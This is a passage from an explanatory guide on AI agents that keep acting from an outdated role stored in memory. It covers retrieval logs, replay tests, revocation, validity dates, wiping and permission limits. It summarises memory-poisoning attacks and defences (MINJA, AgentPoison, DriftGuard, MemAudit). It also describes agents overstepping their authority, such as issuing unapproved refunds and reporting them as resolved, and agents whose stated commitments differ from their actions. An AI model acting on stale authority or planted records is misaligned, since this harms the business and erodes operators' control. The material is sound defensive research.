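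An operator could also look for records that contradict similar ones. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find records planted by an attacker, which tend to stand out when most of the store is sound. After a role change, however, the record that stands out may be the correct one. If thirty records show Lisa managing the Claudes and one note says that she is now a peer, a clean-up based on contradictions could delete the note.

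### Reading the retrieval log

A record does no harm until it reaches the context, so the operator also needs to know what the agent had in front of it when it acted. For the refund on 4 May, a full log might look like this (the details are invented):

| Text in the context | How it got there | Written | Role it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The harness loaded it | 1 May | New |
| MEMORY.md: "Refund late parcels straight away." | The harness loaded it | 31 March | Old |
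| Skill for late parcels | The agent opened it | 12 April | Old |
| Daily note of the $140 refund | A search returned it | 9 March | Old |

A log of searches alone would include the daily note but not the other two old texts. The log should also include the date of the events each record describes, if the store has kept that date, because an agent may write a record long after the events.

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) describe a recorder that captures the requests an agent's harness sends to the model, including any memory that the harness adds but doesn't save in its own history. The recorder also shows whether the model received a whole memory record or only its beginning, which would matter if the missing part was "within my limit". The researchers keep the rest of the context too, because the agent may have planned an action before the record arrived.

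One study used a judge model to rate whether agents had used each memory record in 8,000 attempts at software tasks, across three memory systems. The judge had to cite the steps that showed the record was used. Most of the records were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left 51 to 80 percent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. An old role record in the log is therefore evidence that the agent was exposed to it, but doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

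Comparing tasks with and without an old record doesn't prove that the record caused the agent's action. Suppose the refund agent issues refunds in 30 percent of cases where the log shows that it retrieved an old record, and in 5 percent of the others. The agent mostly retrieves old records for late parcels, and it may be more likely to refund those regardless of what its memory contains. To tell these explanations apart, the operator has to change the memory while keeping the complaint the same.

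### Running the same task with and without a record

A counterfactual test runs a task twice from the same starting point, once with a record in the context and once without it. If the agent acts differently across repeated tests and everything else is the same, the record caused the difference.

*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made 1,041 such comparisons on 45 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 86.9 percent of them, the record had no measurable effect on the agent's behaviour. A record's apparent relevance had almost no correlation with how much it helped (−0.011), so an operator can't pick out the influential records by their search scores.

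Removing one record at a time can hide the influence of duplicates. If the context holds four refunds from March, the agent may still pay when any one of them is missing, so each record will seem to have no effect. If the test repeats the search after each removal, the search may return a fifth old refund in place of the missing one. The MemCredit study reduces this problem by testing each record alongside different selections of the others, and sometimes alone. With an old role, it might be simpler to remove all the suspected records at once and then put them back one at a time.

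Tan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used replays to clean up a store after an attack. They scored each record by how much removing it reduced the harm, combined this with the contradiction score and deleted the worst records. In one test, planted records had made GPT-4o give the attacker's answer to 70 percent of the targeted questions. The clean-up reduced this to zero when planted records made up 20 percent of the store. But the attack still succeeded 60 percent of the time when they made up a quarter of the store, and 90 percent of the time when they made up half. With that many planted records supporting one another, removing a few changed little. After months in one role, an agent's old records could easily exceed a quarter of its store.

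### Predicting a record's effect before the agent acts

Replaying a task for every record takes too long when a customer is waiting. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, instead run the replays in advance and use the results to train a small model that predicts a record's effect. They designed it for records that an attacker has planted. To produce the training data, they:

1. Stop an agent just before an action and save its state.
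2. Have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite one retrieved record, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the rest.
3. Let the agent finish the task from the saved state, once with the original record and once with the rewritten one.
4. Compare the two runs on four components of drift.
5. Do this three times and keep the majority result for each component.

| Component | When it counts as present |
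|---|---|
| Action change | The agent's next action uses a different tool, different details or a different order of steps |
| Attack removal | The attack succeeds with the original record and fails with the rewritten one |
| Violation removal | The agent breaks a rule of the task with the original record but not with the rewritten one |
| Task recovery | The user's task fails with the original record and succeeds with the rewritten one |

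The small model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that outputs four probabilities, one for each component, instead of text. Its input is the record, the other retrieved records, the task and its limits, and the agent's history. It doesn't need to see the agent's next action. Leaving out the history made detection worse on all three benchmarks, so a record's risk seems to depend on when the agent receives it. For example, a log of a March refund may be harmless while the refund agent is tracking a parcel, but it could matter a great deal when the agent is about to close the complaint.

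A record's risk is the highest of its four probabilities. If the risk reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the record and the agent receives the new version. Pan and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold for each defence benchmark that best balanced catching harmful records with avoiding false alarms. The thresholds were between 0.033 and 0.093, so DriftGuard can rewrite records that it rates as probably harmless.

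The detection tests used three benchmarks of planted memories. MINJA uses an agent that works with health records, AgentPoison uses one that plans driving, and MPBench covers six kinds of attack. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The middle columns show how many harmful records each method found when allowed to flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

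| Benchmark | Harmful share of records | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 with examples | Share of DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% | 19% |

DriftGuard did better than Claude Opus 5 on every benchmark, but most of its flags would still be false alarms. Out of 1,000 records in MPBench, about 41 are harmful, and DriftGuard would flag 23 of them along with 96 harmless ones. Pan and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate at the thresholds they used to protect agents.

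A false alarm does little harm if the rewritten record remains useful, and overall the rewriting seems to have helped. On three further benchmarks, Mem2ActBench, STATE-Bench and DBBench, attacks succeeded between 20 and 77 percent of the time without a defence and between 3 and 6 percent with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their tasks. However, when Pan and colleagues set the threshold close to zero, DriftGuard rewrote nearly every record and task success collapsed.

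DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens to each task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for the next fastest defence. Rewriting took about 80 percent of the added time. Running the replays during the task would have taken about 20 times as long.

DriftGuard may work less well on old roles, which nobody has tested it on. The skill "Late parcel: check tracking, issue refund, tell customer" contains nothing malicious, and the rewriting model is instructed to keep useful procedures. DriftGuard might therefore flag the skill correctly but leave "issue refund" in place. An operator would need to retrain the small model on replays of old role records and tell the rewriting model what the current role allows. DriftGuard also learns from changes to one record at a time, so it could underestimate the harm from old refunds that are harmful only as a group.

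### Watching what the agent does

The most direct evidence that an agent is acting from an old role is an action that its new role doesn't allow. The refund agent's operator could list every payment since 1 May that Dana didn't approve, without looking at the agent's memory.

The usual measures of performance can miss actions that an agent takes from an old role. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) studied systems that divide a job between several language models, and found that the final answers became more accurate when models strayed from their assigned parts. *ATC* (2026), which studies role drift in groups of agents, notes that an output can be correct even if the agent had no authority to produce it. For example, a customer who gets an unauthorised refund will probably be satisfied, and the agent may report the complaint as resolved.

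Agents' statements about themselves can be just as misleading. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator moves an agent to a different model. They gave three open models the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners and the same persona, an assistant that always follows policy. Each agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action in a workplace scenario and responded to a challenge to that choice. A fourth model judged the answers.

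In all 5,760 runs, the judge rated the agent's stated commitment to policy as strong or absolute, so by that measure the agent's identity survived every change of model. The agents' final decisions differed more:

| Model | Runs with a strong stated commitment | Final decisions that followed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% |

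Gemma differed significantly from both DeepSeek and GLM, although the difference from DeepSeek was barely significant and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek and GLM did not differ significantly from each other. The drift was therefore modest, but the interviews detected none of it. The opening question was also very general. A specific question, such as "What would you do with a $140 complaint about a late parcel?", might reveal more than one about policy, but Kang and colleagues did not test specific questions. They changed the model and kept the role, so the experiment is more useful for deciding how to test an agent than for estimating how often old roles persist.

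Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose a broader set of measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Whether the agent gives the expected name and role each time it starts |
| Continuity | Whether it remembers information from earlier in a session |
| Consistency | Whether it gives the same answer to differently worded questions |
| Persistence | Whether its account of itself and its goals stays the same between sessions |
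| Recovery | Whether it returns to its original state after something disturbs it |

These metrics mostly score what an agent writes, and some can mislead after a role change. An agent that still calls itself the manager in every session would score perfectly on persistence. The persistence formula also divides each difference between sessions by the largest difference found, so with only two sessions, one before the change and one after, even a trivial rewording would produce a score near zero. The recovery score is easier to adapt because it is roughly 1 minus the residual ratio. The operator would use the new role as the reference, since the aim is for the agent to reach that role, not return to the old one.

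Perrier and Bennett's small experiments with GPT-4o mini also suggest that these scores may not predict performance. The agents scored zero on identifiability in all five experiments, yet some still planned well.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes that an agent should keep its declared role across sessions, refuse requests that go beyond it, make any change of role explicit, and point out when a request conflicts with the role. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant says it doesn't diagnose or prescribe, but later tells a user with painful urination that the symptom sounds like an infection and recommends an antibiotic.

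These criteria have no test procedure or pass mark, but an operator could build a test from them. For example, when a customer asks for a refund, the refund agent should pass on a recommendation and explain that Dana has to approve the refund. The requirement to make role changes explicit is harder to apply, because an operator can edit SOUL.md without telling the agent. Natangelo also writes about negotiating role changes, which makes sense with an operator but not with a customer who wants the agent to go back to paying refunds.

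### A test for a role change

A useful test needs tasks that call for different actions under the old and new roles. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) tests misleading memories in a similar way. It changes one factor so that a pattern in the agent's memory no longer applies, and keeps the task the same where possible. For the refund agent, the changed factor is who may approve a payment. In March, the agent was supposed to respond to a complaint about a late $140 parcel by issuing a refund, but in May it should send Dana a recommendation instead. The test should also include tasks that both roles handle the same way, such as finding a parcel, to show whether clearing the memory makes the agent worse at its job.

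The operator would run the test on copies of the agent connected to a dummy payment tool. Otherwise the test could pay real customers, and the agent would save its answers as new records. Ding and colleagues also used copies in their drift tests, asking their questions in a copy of each session and then discarding it.

Here are invented results for 100 complaints that the agent could have refunded in its old role:

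| When | Role description | Memory | Refunds issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Old | Kept | 90 |
| After the change | New | Kept | 24 |
| After the change | New | Cleared | 4 |

The new role with a cleared memory serves as the control, so the residual ratio, the share of the old behaviour that remains, is

(24 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 0.23

The agent has kept 23 percent of the difference between its old behaviour and the control. The operator should look at the counts as well as the ratio. If the agent had issued only 30 refunds before the change, the same 20 extra refunds would give a ratio of 0.77, even though the shop would lose just as much money.

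Testing the agent with its memory cleared helps to locate the fault. If the agent still issued 85 refunds, stored records would not be the main cause. The operator should then check the current instructions for another copy of the old role, or consider whether the model tends to pay refunds anyway. The test works only if the operator clears saved skills, MEMORY.md and standing intents as well as the searchable notes.

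Comparing the outcome of each complaint with and without memory gives more detail than comparing totals. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. In 120 formal verification tasks, one method's memory turned 17 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, for a net gain of 6. Similarly, the refund agent's 20 extra refunds might be the net result of 22 complaints that it refunded only with its memory and 2 that it refunded only without it. Those 22 complaints are the ones to replay with particular records removed.

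### Chance, judges and rare failures

An agent can act differently on the same complaint from one run to the next. With 100 separate complaints in each condition, the difference between 24 and 4 refunds has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 29 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same 20-point difference with only 20 complaints in each condition, 5 refunds against 1, would have an interval that includes zero.

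Running the same condition twice shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. Kang and colleagues did this for each model and found that the two sets of runs differed by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. If the refund agent issued 24 refunds in one run and 35 in a second run with the same role and memory, its operator would need to test it on more complaints before drawing conclusions.

Counting refunds doesn't require a judge, because the harness can record whether the agent called the payment tool. Lisa's case needs one to decide whether "Could you look at this next?" is a request or an order. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) used a model to label cases in which agents acted on outdated information. Two passes by this judge agreed at 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but a judge from another model family agreed with it at only 0.37. Where human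 reviewers disagreed with the judge, they found less drift. Ding and colleagues found similarly low agreement, 0.42, between judges rating assistant manner.

Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose Lisa gives orders in 2 percent of its messages, and the judge catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the acceptable messages. It would report a rate of 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Comparing two conditions is safer if the judge's error rates are the same in both. With the rates above, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 17. The judge shouldn't see which role description or memory the agent had, because that could make its error rates differ between conditions.

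An agent can also pass every test and fail on rare occasions. If it passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 complaints without an unauthorised refund, the rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 complaints without an unauthorised refund.

An operator can find rare failures sooner by choosing complaints that closely match old ones, or by placing an old record in every context. The failure rate in these difficult cases will probably be higher than in ordinary work. The operator should also repeat the test after a few weeks, because a nightly process may have moved an old duty into permanent memory in the meantime.

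## Retiring old role records and limiting their effect

Suppose the test shows that the refund agent pays customers mainly because of what is in its memory. The operator then has to keep the old records out of the context. There are four common ways to do this:

| Method | What happens to an old record | What the store keeps | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The operator or harness erases it | Nothing | Copies in summaries, lessons and skills |
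| Overwriting | A newer version replaces its text | Only the new version | Old records that the system doesn't match to the new one |
| Validity dates | It gets an end date | Both versions, with the period in which each applied | Records of events, which never stop being true |
| Revocation | It gets a mark that makes ordinary searches skip it | The full text, for audit | Copies that nobody has marked |

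All four methods reduce the model's exposure to old records. Under the lower bound that Zhou and colleagues proved, this helps most when the model often follows such records. An anchor acts on the model's response instead, so an operator can use an anchor alongside them. Nobody has compared the four methods after a role change, and the existing evidence comes from work on facts, preferences and tools.

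Ranking the current record first is not enough. In StaleBench, Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, and that result was current 98.9 percent of the time. One store put each new version of a fact in the old version's place, and the other kept every version. They therefore differed only in the four results below the top one. Two models then answered the questions from all five results:

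| Model | Old versions replaced | Old versions kept | Old versions kept, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Showing the year of each statement removed nearly all the harm. Dates would probably help less with a role, because the date on a March refund shows when the agent paid the customer but not that the agent is no longer authorized to issue refunds.

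Overwriting also depends on recognising that two records concern the same thing. Murshed's simplest rule did this by looking for the subject's full name. With this rule, the top result was current for 97.2 percent of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9 percent when later statements used a short form. The refund agent's records are even harder to match, since most don't mention its role.

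A model can do the matching, but it may remove too much. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that finds the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the top result was current for 95.3 percent of 150 questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, it was current for 85.3 percent, and no version of 13.3 percent of the facts remained in the results. The smaller model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. An operator needs a backup to undo a mistaken deletion, but not to undo a mistaken revocation.

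### Validity dates in Graphiti

Graphiti, the engine behind the agent memory system Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and gives each link a period of validity. When new information contradicts a fact, Graphiti sets an end date on the old fact but keeps it. *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that this lets operators look up what an agent's memory held at any earlier moment. If someone asks in June why the refund agent paid $140 on 9 March, the operator can show that the agent had the authority to make that payment that day.

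End dates help only if the search uses them. In Murshed's test, Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as ended, but its default search ignored the end dates. The top result was current for 34.7 percent of questions, worse than the 46.0 percent from plain similarity search. When Murshed ranked valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3 percent, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3 to 89.3 percent. Operators should therefore check what a search returns, even when the database contains end dates.

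The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* drops replaced records during the search, before any results reach the model, and it doesn't need a model to judge them. A search takes about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that use a model to rerank or check the results.

Validity dates suit role statements. Graphiti could store "The agent approves refunds of up to $200" as true from 2 March to 30 April. The record of the 9 March refund describes a past event, which no later fact can make untrue. A system that looks for contradictions would therefore leave that record in ordinary search, where the agent could still copy it.

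### How TEPA revokes a record

Zhou and colleagues designed TEPA for changes that nobody announces. The agent has to infer from its results that an old record has stopped being right. TEPA calls each record a precedent and stores six things with it:

- **A conflict key**, which identifies what the precedent is about, such as a kind of task.
- **A value**, which is what the precedent claims or recommends.
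- **A support count**, *s*.
- **A conflict count**, *f*.
- **A state**, which is hypothesis, active or revoked.
- **The time of creation.**

Only active precedents can reach the context. After each task, TEPA updates them as follows:

1. It extracts a key and a value from what happened.
2. It finds the active precedents with the same key. If a precedent has the same value, its support count rises by one. If the value differs, its conflict count rises by one.
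3. It estimates the probability that each of these precedents still holds.
4. It moves a precedent to the archive if the estimate is below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also does so if the precedent's recent success rate is below 0.34, once at least three outcomes are available.
5. After three observations in favour of a new value, it creates a hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes active when its own estimate reaches 0.6.

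The estimate is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The added numbers act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a precedent with no evidence starts at 0.5.

On its own, the estimate would respond slowly to a role change. A precedent with 40 supports and no conflicts has an estimate of 0.98, and 95 conflicts would be needed to bring it below 0.3. The rule about recent outcomes responds much faster. If it used the last three outcomes, two conflicts would be enough, because one success in three is 0.333. Zhou and colleagues found that using a longer history slowed the agent's adaptation.

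They tested TEPA on a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each task. Partway through, a hidden change made the previously correct tool wrong. Each of 50 runs had four phases of 40 tasks, and the phase of full reversal gave these results:

| Memory | Success during full reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only (every record stays active) | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins (the newest value replaces the old one) | 0.210 |
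| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clears its memory after detecting a failure | 0.796 |
| Clears its memory at the exact moment of the change | 0.812 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

TEPA's score amounts to two failures in 40 tasks, and it fell to 0.211 with revocation switched off. A version with real data files gave almost the same results, with 0.203 for both append-only and last-write-wins, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA.

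Last-write-wins replaces old values with new ones, but in this test it saved only successful experiences. After the reversal, the agent followed the old record, failed and saved nothing, so the old record was still there for the next task. On MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that gives the agent each new fact directly, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890.

The refund agent would be a harder case for TEPA, because its unauthorised refunds look like successes. The payment goes through and the customer is satisfied. If TEPA counted these refunds as successes, each one would strengthen the old precedent. TEPA would have to count any refund without Dana's approval as a failure, which would require information about the new role from outside the agent.

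Even then, TEPA would learn from mistakes that the shop could have avoided. If the agent handles 20 kinds of complaint, each with its own key, and needs two failures to revoke each old precedent, it would issue 40 unauthorised refunds before all 20 were revoked. An operator who knows that the role changed on 1 May can revoke them all that day.

The tests also simplified the problem. Fixed programs, not language models, chose the agent's actions, and every record had a correct key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 5, 10 and 20 percent of the keys, success during the reversal fell to 0.908, 0.886 and 0.777. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new precedents before using them scored 0.910 overall, but an agent with no memory did equally well. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040 and append-only memory scored 0.080. With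 a very long history, TEPA scored zero and append-only memory scored 0.350.

### Choosing the current record after the search

A harness can also leave stored records unchanged and resolve conflicts among the ones a search returns. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) first have a model list every retrieved statement that matches the question, without choosing between them. A short program then picks the statement with the highest version number.

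They tested this on GPT-4o mini with numbered facts from MemoryAgentBench, and always retrieved the same ten statements for a given question:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matches, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matches, then a program picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

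Most of the gain came from listing the matches first. Once the model had a clean list, it could usually pick the newest statement itself. But the direct method also used a different prompt and a setting that made answers more random, so the table doesn't show how much the list alone contributed.

The method needs explicit version numbers or dates, and it suits only questions about the current state. On 45 questions about updated information from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, it got 26 right and the direct method got 29. This difference could easily be due to chance. One question it missed was about the previous state, which a rule that always picks the newest record can't return.

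Relying on the newest record may also give the agent the wrong role. The log of the $310 refund on 4 May, for example, is newer than the role description of 1 May. A better rule would give the operator's latest role description priority over anything the agent wrote, whatever the dates.

The same applies when several agents share a store. If Claude 1 writes that Lisa is the manager after Lisa has recorded that they are peers, a last-write-wins rule would keep Claude 1's version. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) replaces last-write-wins with fixed rules that can leave a conflict open. These rules reduced wrong overwrites by 67.8 percent on one benchmark and 45.3 percent on another, but settled fewer cases. Leaving a conflict about authority open is reasonable if the harness then asks the operator.

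### Letting a model maintain the memory

Fixed rules can't tell that a broken leg makes a cycling commute out of date. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that asks a model to make such connections when new information arrives. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts possible changes in the user's situation from the new conversation.
2. CUPMem collects old records from the parts of memory that the changes touch directly, from related parts that they might affect, and from a wider search.
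3. A model decides whether to keep each old record, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.
4. When the user asks something, the answering model treats stale records as history. If the current state is unknown, it may not fall back on the old one.

The decision in the third step matters as much as the search. In 60.5 percent of cases where new evidence arrived in LightMem, the old evidence was among the three records it compared. LightMem classified only 3.3 percent of these old records as needing an update.

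CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy on the STALE benchmark from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The gains varied a good deal by question:

| Question | GPT-4o mini, direct change | CUPMem, direct change | GPT-4o mini, indirect change | CUPMem, indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the old state | 30.0% | 91.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| Assumes the old state | 0% | 78.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary request | 11.0% | 32.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |

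The indirect changes are the closest to a role change, because "Dana approves refunds" doesn't mention the skill for late parcels either. CUPMem's search of related areas might find that skill, but someone would first have to replace its categories for a user's life with ones for duties and authority. Most of the complaints the refund agent handles are ordinary requests, and CUPMem did worst on those, so the agent would probably be better at answering a question about its old role than at handling the next parcel correctly.

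Some evidence also weighs against letting an agent maintain its own memory. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent correctly when it had the full conversation, but only 77 percent when it relied on a memory of limited size that it maintained itself. The full conversation contained the outdated facts too, so the model could usually tell which facts were current, but it did worse when it had to decide what to keep.

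A larger memory didn't solve this. In a comparison using only 25 questions, accuracy with a self-maintained memory fell from 68 to 28 percent as the conversation grew to 24 times its original length, and it stayed at 28 percent when the memory grew in proportion. Training helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 9.0 to 16.7 percent on new conversations. An operator who tells the refund agent to "forget your old role" is relying on this weak ability, and has no guarantee that the note about Dana will survive the next summary.

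### Deleting records by use or results

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting records of an agent's past work. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. This rule cut memory by 60 to 85 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Much of what agents store therefore seems unnecessary.

The other rule removes records that the agent has retrieved several times with poor results on average. Its value depended on who judged the results:

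| Agent | Judged by the known answer: before | After deletion | Judged by a model: before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| AgentDriver | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Neither rule is likely to retire an old role. The refund agent retrieves its March logs all the time, so the rule about use would keep them. That rule might delete the note about Dana instead, because the agent rarely retrieves it when handling complaints about parcels. The rule about results would also keep the March logs if it measured customer satisfaction. A judge that knew the new role could mark the refunds as failures, but the agent would have to issue several refunds before the rule took effect.

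### One role change, many records

TEPA and the version rule compare only records about the same subject, but a role change can affect records on many subjects, and no key connects them. CUPMem also searches related parts of memory, but a model then has to judge each record CUPMem finds.

The harness could label each record it saves with the version of the role then in force. Everything the refund agent stored before May would be labelled "role 1", and the operator could find it all with one query on 1 May. No model would have to judge whether a record reflects the old role. A summary or skill would need the labels of the records it was based on as well as its own. Otherwise, a summary written in June from March conversations would have only the new label. This measure is simple, but nobody appears to have tested it, and it can't help with records that the agent has already saved without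 labels.

*MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory system with more detailed labels. Each record includes the kind of task, the action taken, the tools or websites it covers and the condition under which it applies. The refund agent's skill could have the condition "while the agent may approve refunds". The system compares labels to find records that cover similar situations but recommend different actions. It then resolves the conflict using a verifier's label, reward, confidence, recency and use. Counting use would favour an old role that the agent still acts on every day, so an operator would want the condition to take priority over the other criteria.

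Labels also don't separate useful knowledge from old authority within a record. The skill for late parcels has three steps, and only "issue refund" is wrong. A March log might show that a courier's tracking page runs a day late, and revoking the log would also remove that information, which the agent still needs.

The operator could have a model copy such knowledge into separate records before revoking the log. For example, the model could save "This courier's tracking page is often a day behind" and leave out what the agent paid. Someone should check the new records, because a model asked to summarise refund logs may well write that refunds settle complaints quickly.

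### Wiping, rewriting and relabelling

Wiping the whole memory is the surest way to remove an old role, if the operator also wipes skills, permanent memory and standing intents. The agent must then relearn what it knew about couriers and customers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an agent with no memory did better than one that kept outdated records, so a wipe makes sense when old authority is dangerous or the memory holds little of value. Wiping also takes far less time than sorting thousands of records.

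Rewriting keeps more of the memory but can make it false. In Lisa's case, the clean-up changed the wording of old files to fit the new role. If the refund agent's operator did the same, the 9 March log entry might become "Recommended a $140 refund to Dana." Because models copy examples, the new wording could help the agent learn its new role. But Dana made no decision that day, and the shop's bank records would show that the agent paid. If the customer later disputed the amount, the agent might say that Dana had approved it.

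An accurate record also helps the operator. If a customer complains in June about a refund from April, someone needs to know who authorised it and under what rules. Murshed warns against overwriting when the history is itself the record, as in audits. With an append-only log like the one Lam and colleagues propose, the operator could change what the agent reads while keeping the original record. If the agent needs examples of its new role, the operator can write them and label them as examples.

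Relabelling leaves the record's text unchanged and adds a line such as "Written under a role that ended on 30 April." Models seem to use such labels. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* reports that removing a marker of outdated facts from an earlier benchmark lowered the tested systems' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. But in Xu and colleagues' tool experiments, labelling old notes with their version helped much less than placing the current documentation beside them. A better label for a refund log would therefore include the current rule: "The agent may no longer issue refunds. Draft a recommendation for Dana."

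A relabelled record still shows the agent paying a customer, and a later summary may drop the label. Revoking most old logs is safer, because it hides them from the model but keeps them available to the operator. Relabelling is more useful for the few records the agent has to consult, such as a customer's refund history. Skills and permanent memory are instructions for future work rather than accounts of the past, so the operator can rewrite them without falsifying anything, as long as the old version is kept.

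### Limits outside the text

Tool permissions limit the effect of an old role record even when every other measure fails. If the harness gives the payment tool only to agents in role 1, an agent in role 2 can't use it to pay a customer, whatever its memory contains. The harness must check the role itself, because a model that misidentifies its role can also misidentify its permissions. The rule should also cover scheduled jobs and saved scripts, which may have their own access to the payment system.

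The refusal can also correct the agent by putting the current rule in its context just when the agent needs it. Unlike the calendar, which silently accepted outdated requests, a payment tool could return the message "Refunds need Dana's approval. Draft a recommendation."

Some duties don't depend on a tool that the operator can take away. Lisa gave orders in ordinary messages, so the best Martin could do through the harness would be to remove Lisa from any system that assigns tasks and change the Claudes' instructions so that they no longer treat its messages as orders.

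Only the operator should be able to save a role record, meaning a statement of what the agent is allowed to do. The agent may still note that it handled a complaint. If the operator added the new role description to the protected core facts in Lam and colleagues' framework, the harness could stop the agent from saving "I refund late parcels straight away" but would let it save "Refunded $310 on 4 May", which is true. This check would slow down every save.

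Provenance labels, like the ones OpenClaw uses to mark a memory's origin, help against planted role records but don't show whether a record is current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* points out that a memory's link to its source stays correct even after a newer record withdraws the information in that source. For example, a label that correctly attributes the $200 limit to the operator doesn't show whether the limit still applies. The harness therefore needs to check both who wrote a role record and whether that version of the role is still in force.

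Access rules can keep old records from spreading between agents. Lam and colleagues propose that each search return only what the agent is permitted to read. They also list separating memory by role as a remedy for role drift, but don't work it out in detail. The refund agent, for example, could search the "role 2" section by default and ask for older records when it needed a customer's history.

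Existing plans also need to be reviewed. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes teams of agents that read up-to-date information and still carry out a plan based on a requirement that has since changed. If the refund agent queued ten payments on 30 April for the next morning, correcting its memory on 1 May would not cancel them.

### A procedure for changing a role

The operator should change the agent's permissions before its memory, because sorting the records may take days and the agent could do harm in the meantime. The operator should also pause any background process that promotes old notes to permanent memory. The procedure below combines measures that researchers have tested separately, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

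| Step | What to do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the agent, its scheduled jobs and its background memory process. | Nothing specific to roles |
| 2 | Remove the tools and access that only the old role needed. | Nothing specific to roles, but the limit doesn't depend on the model |
| 3 | Save a read-only copy of the memory where the agent can't search it. | Nothing specific to roles |
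| 4 | Write the new role, with its start date, what the agent may no longer do and who now decides. Replace every other copy, including those that other agents read. | Models handle stated changes better than implied ones |
| 5 | Find old role records by role label, date and tool call, then by meaning. | Nothing specific to roles |
| 6 | Copy out useful knowledge, revoke the old records and check that searches skip them. | Revocation works for facts and tool choices with clear keys (Zhou and colleagues, Murshed) |
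| 7 | Rewrite skills, permanent memory and standing intents to fit the new role. | Current documentation beside outdated notes improved tool use |
| 8 | Cancel or recheck plans and queued work. | Chen and colleagues study the problem with changed requirements |
| 9 | Start a new session, with a few labelled examples of the new role. | Agents copy examples, good or bad (Xiong and colleagues) |
| 10 | Test copies of the agent with its memory kept and with it cleared. | Similar comparisons for preferences and planted records |
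| 11 | Restart the agent, monitor its actions and repeat the test after a few weeks. | Nothing specific to roles |

If little in the memory is worth keeping, the operator can wipe it instead of following steps 5 to 7. The test in step 10 is also worth repeating after the memory software is updated. Murshed found that an older release of Mem0 determined whether each new memory should update an existing one, and that a later release no longer did.
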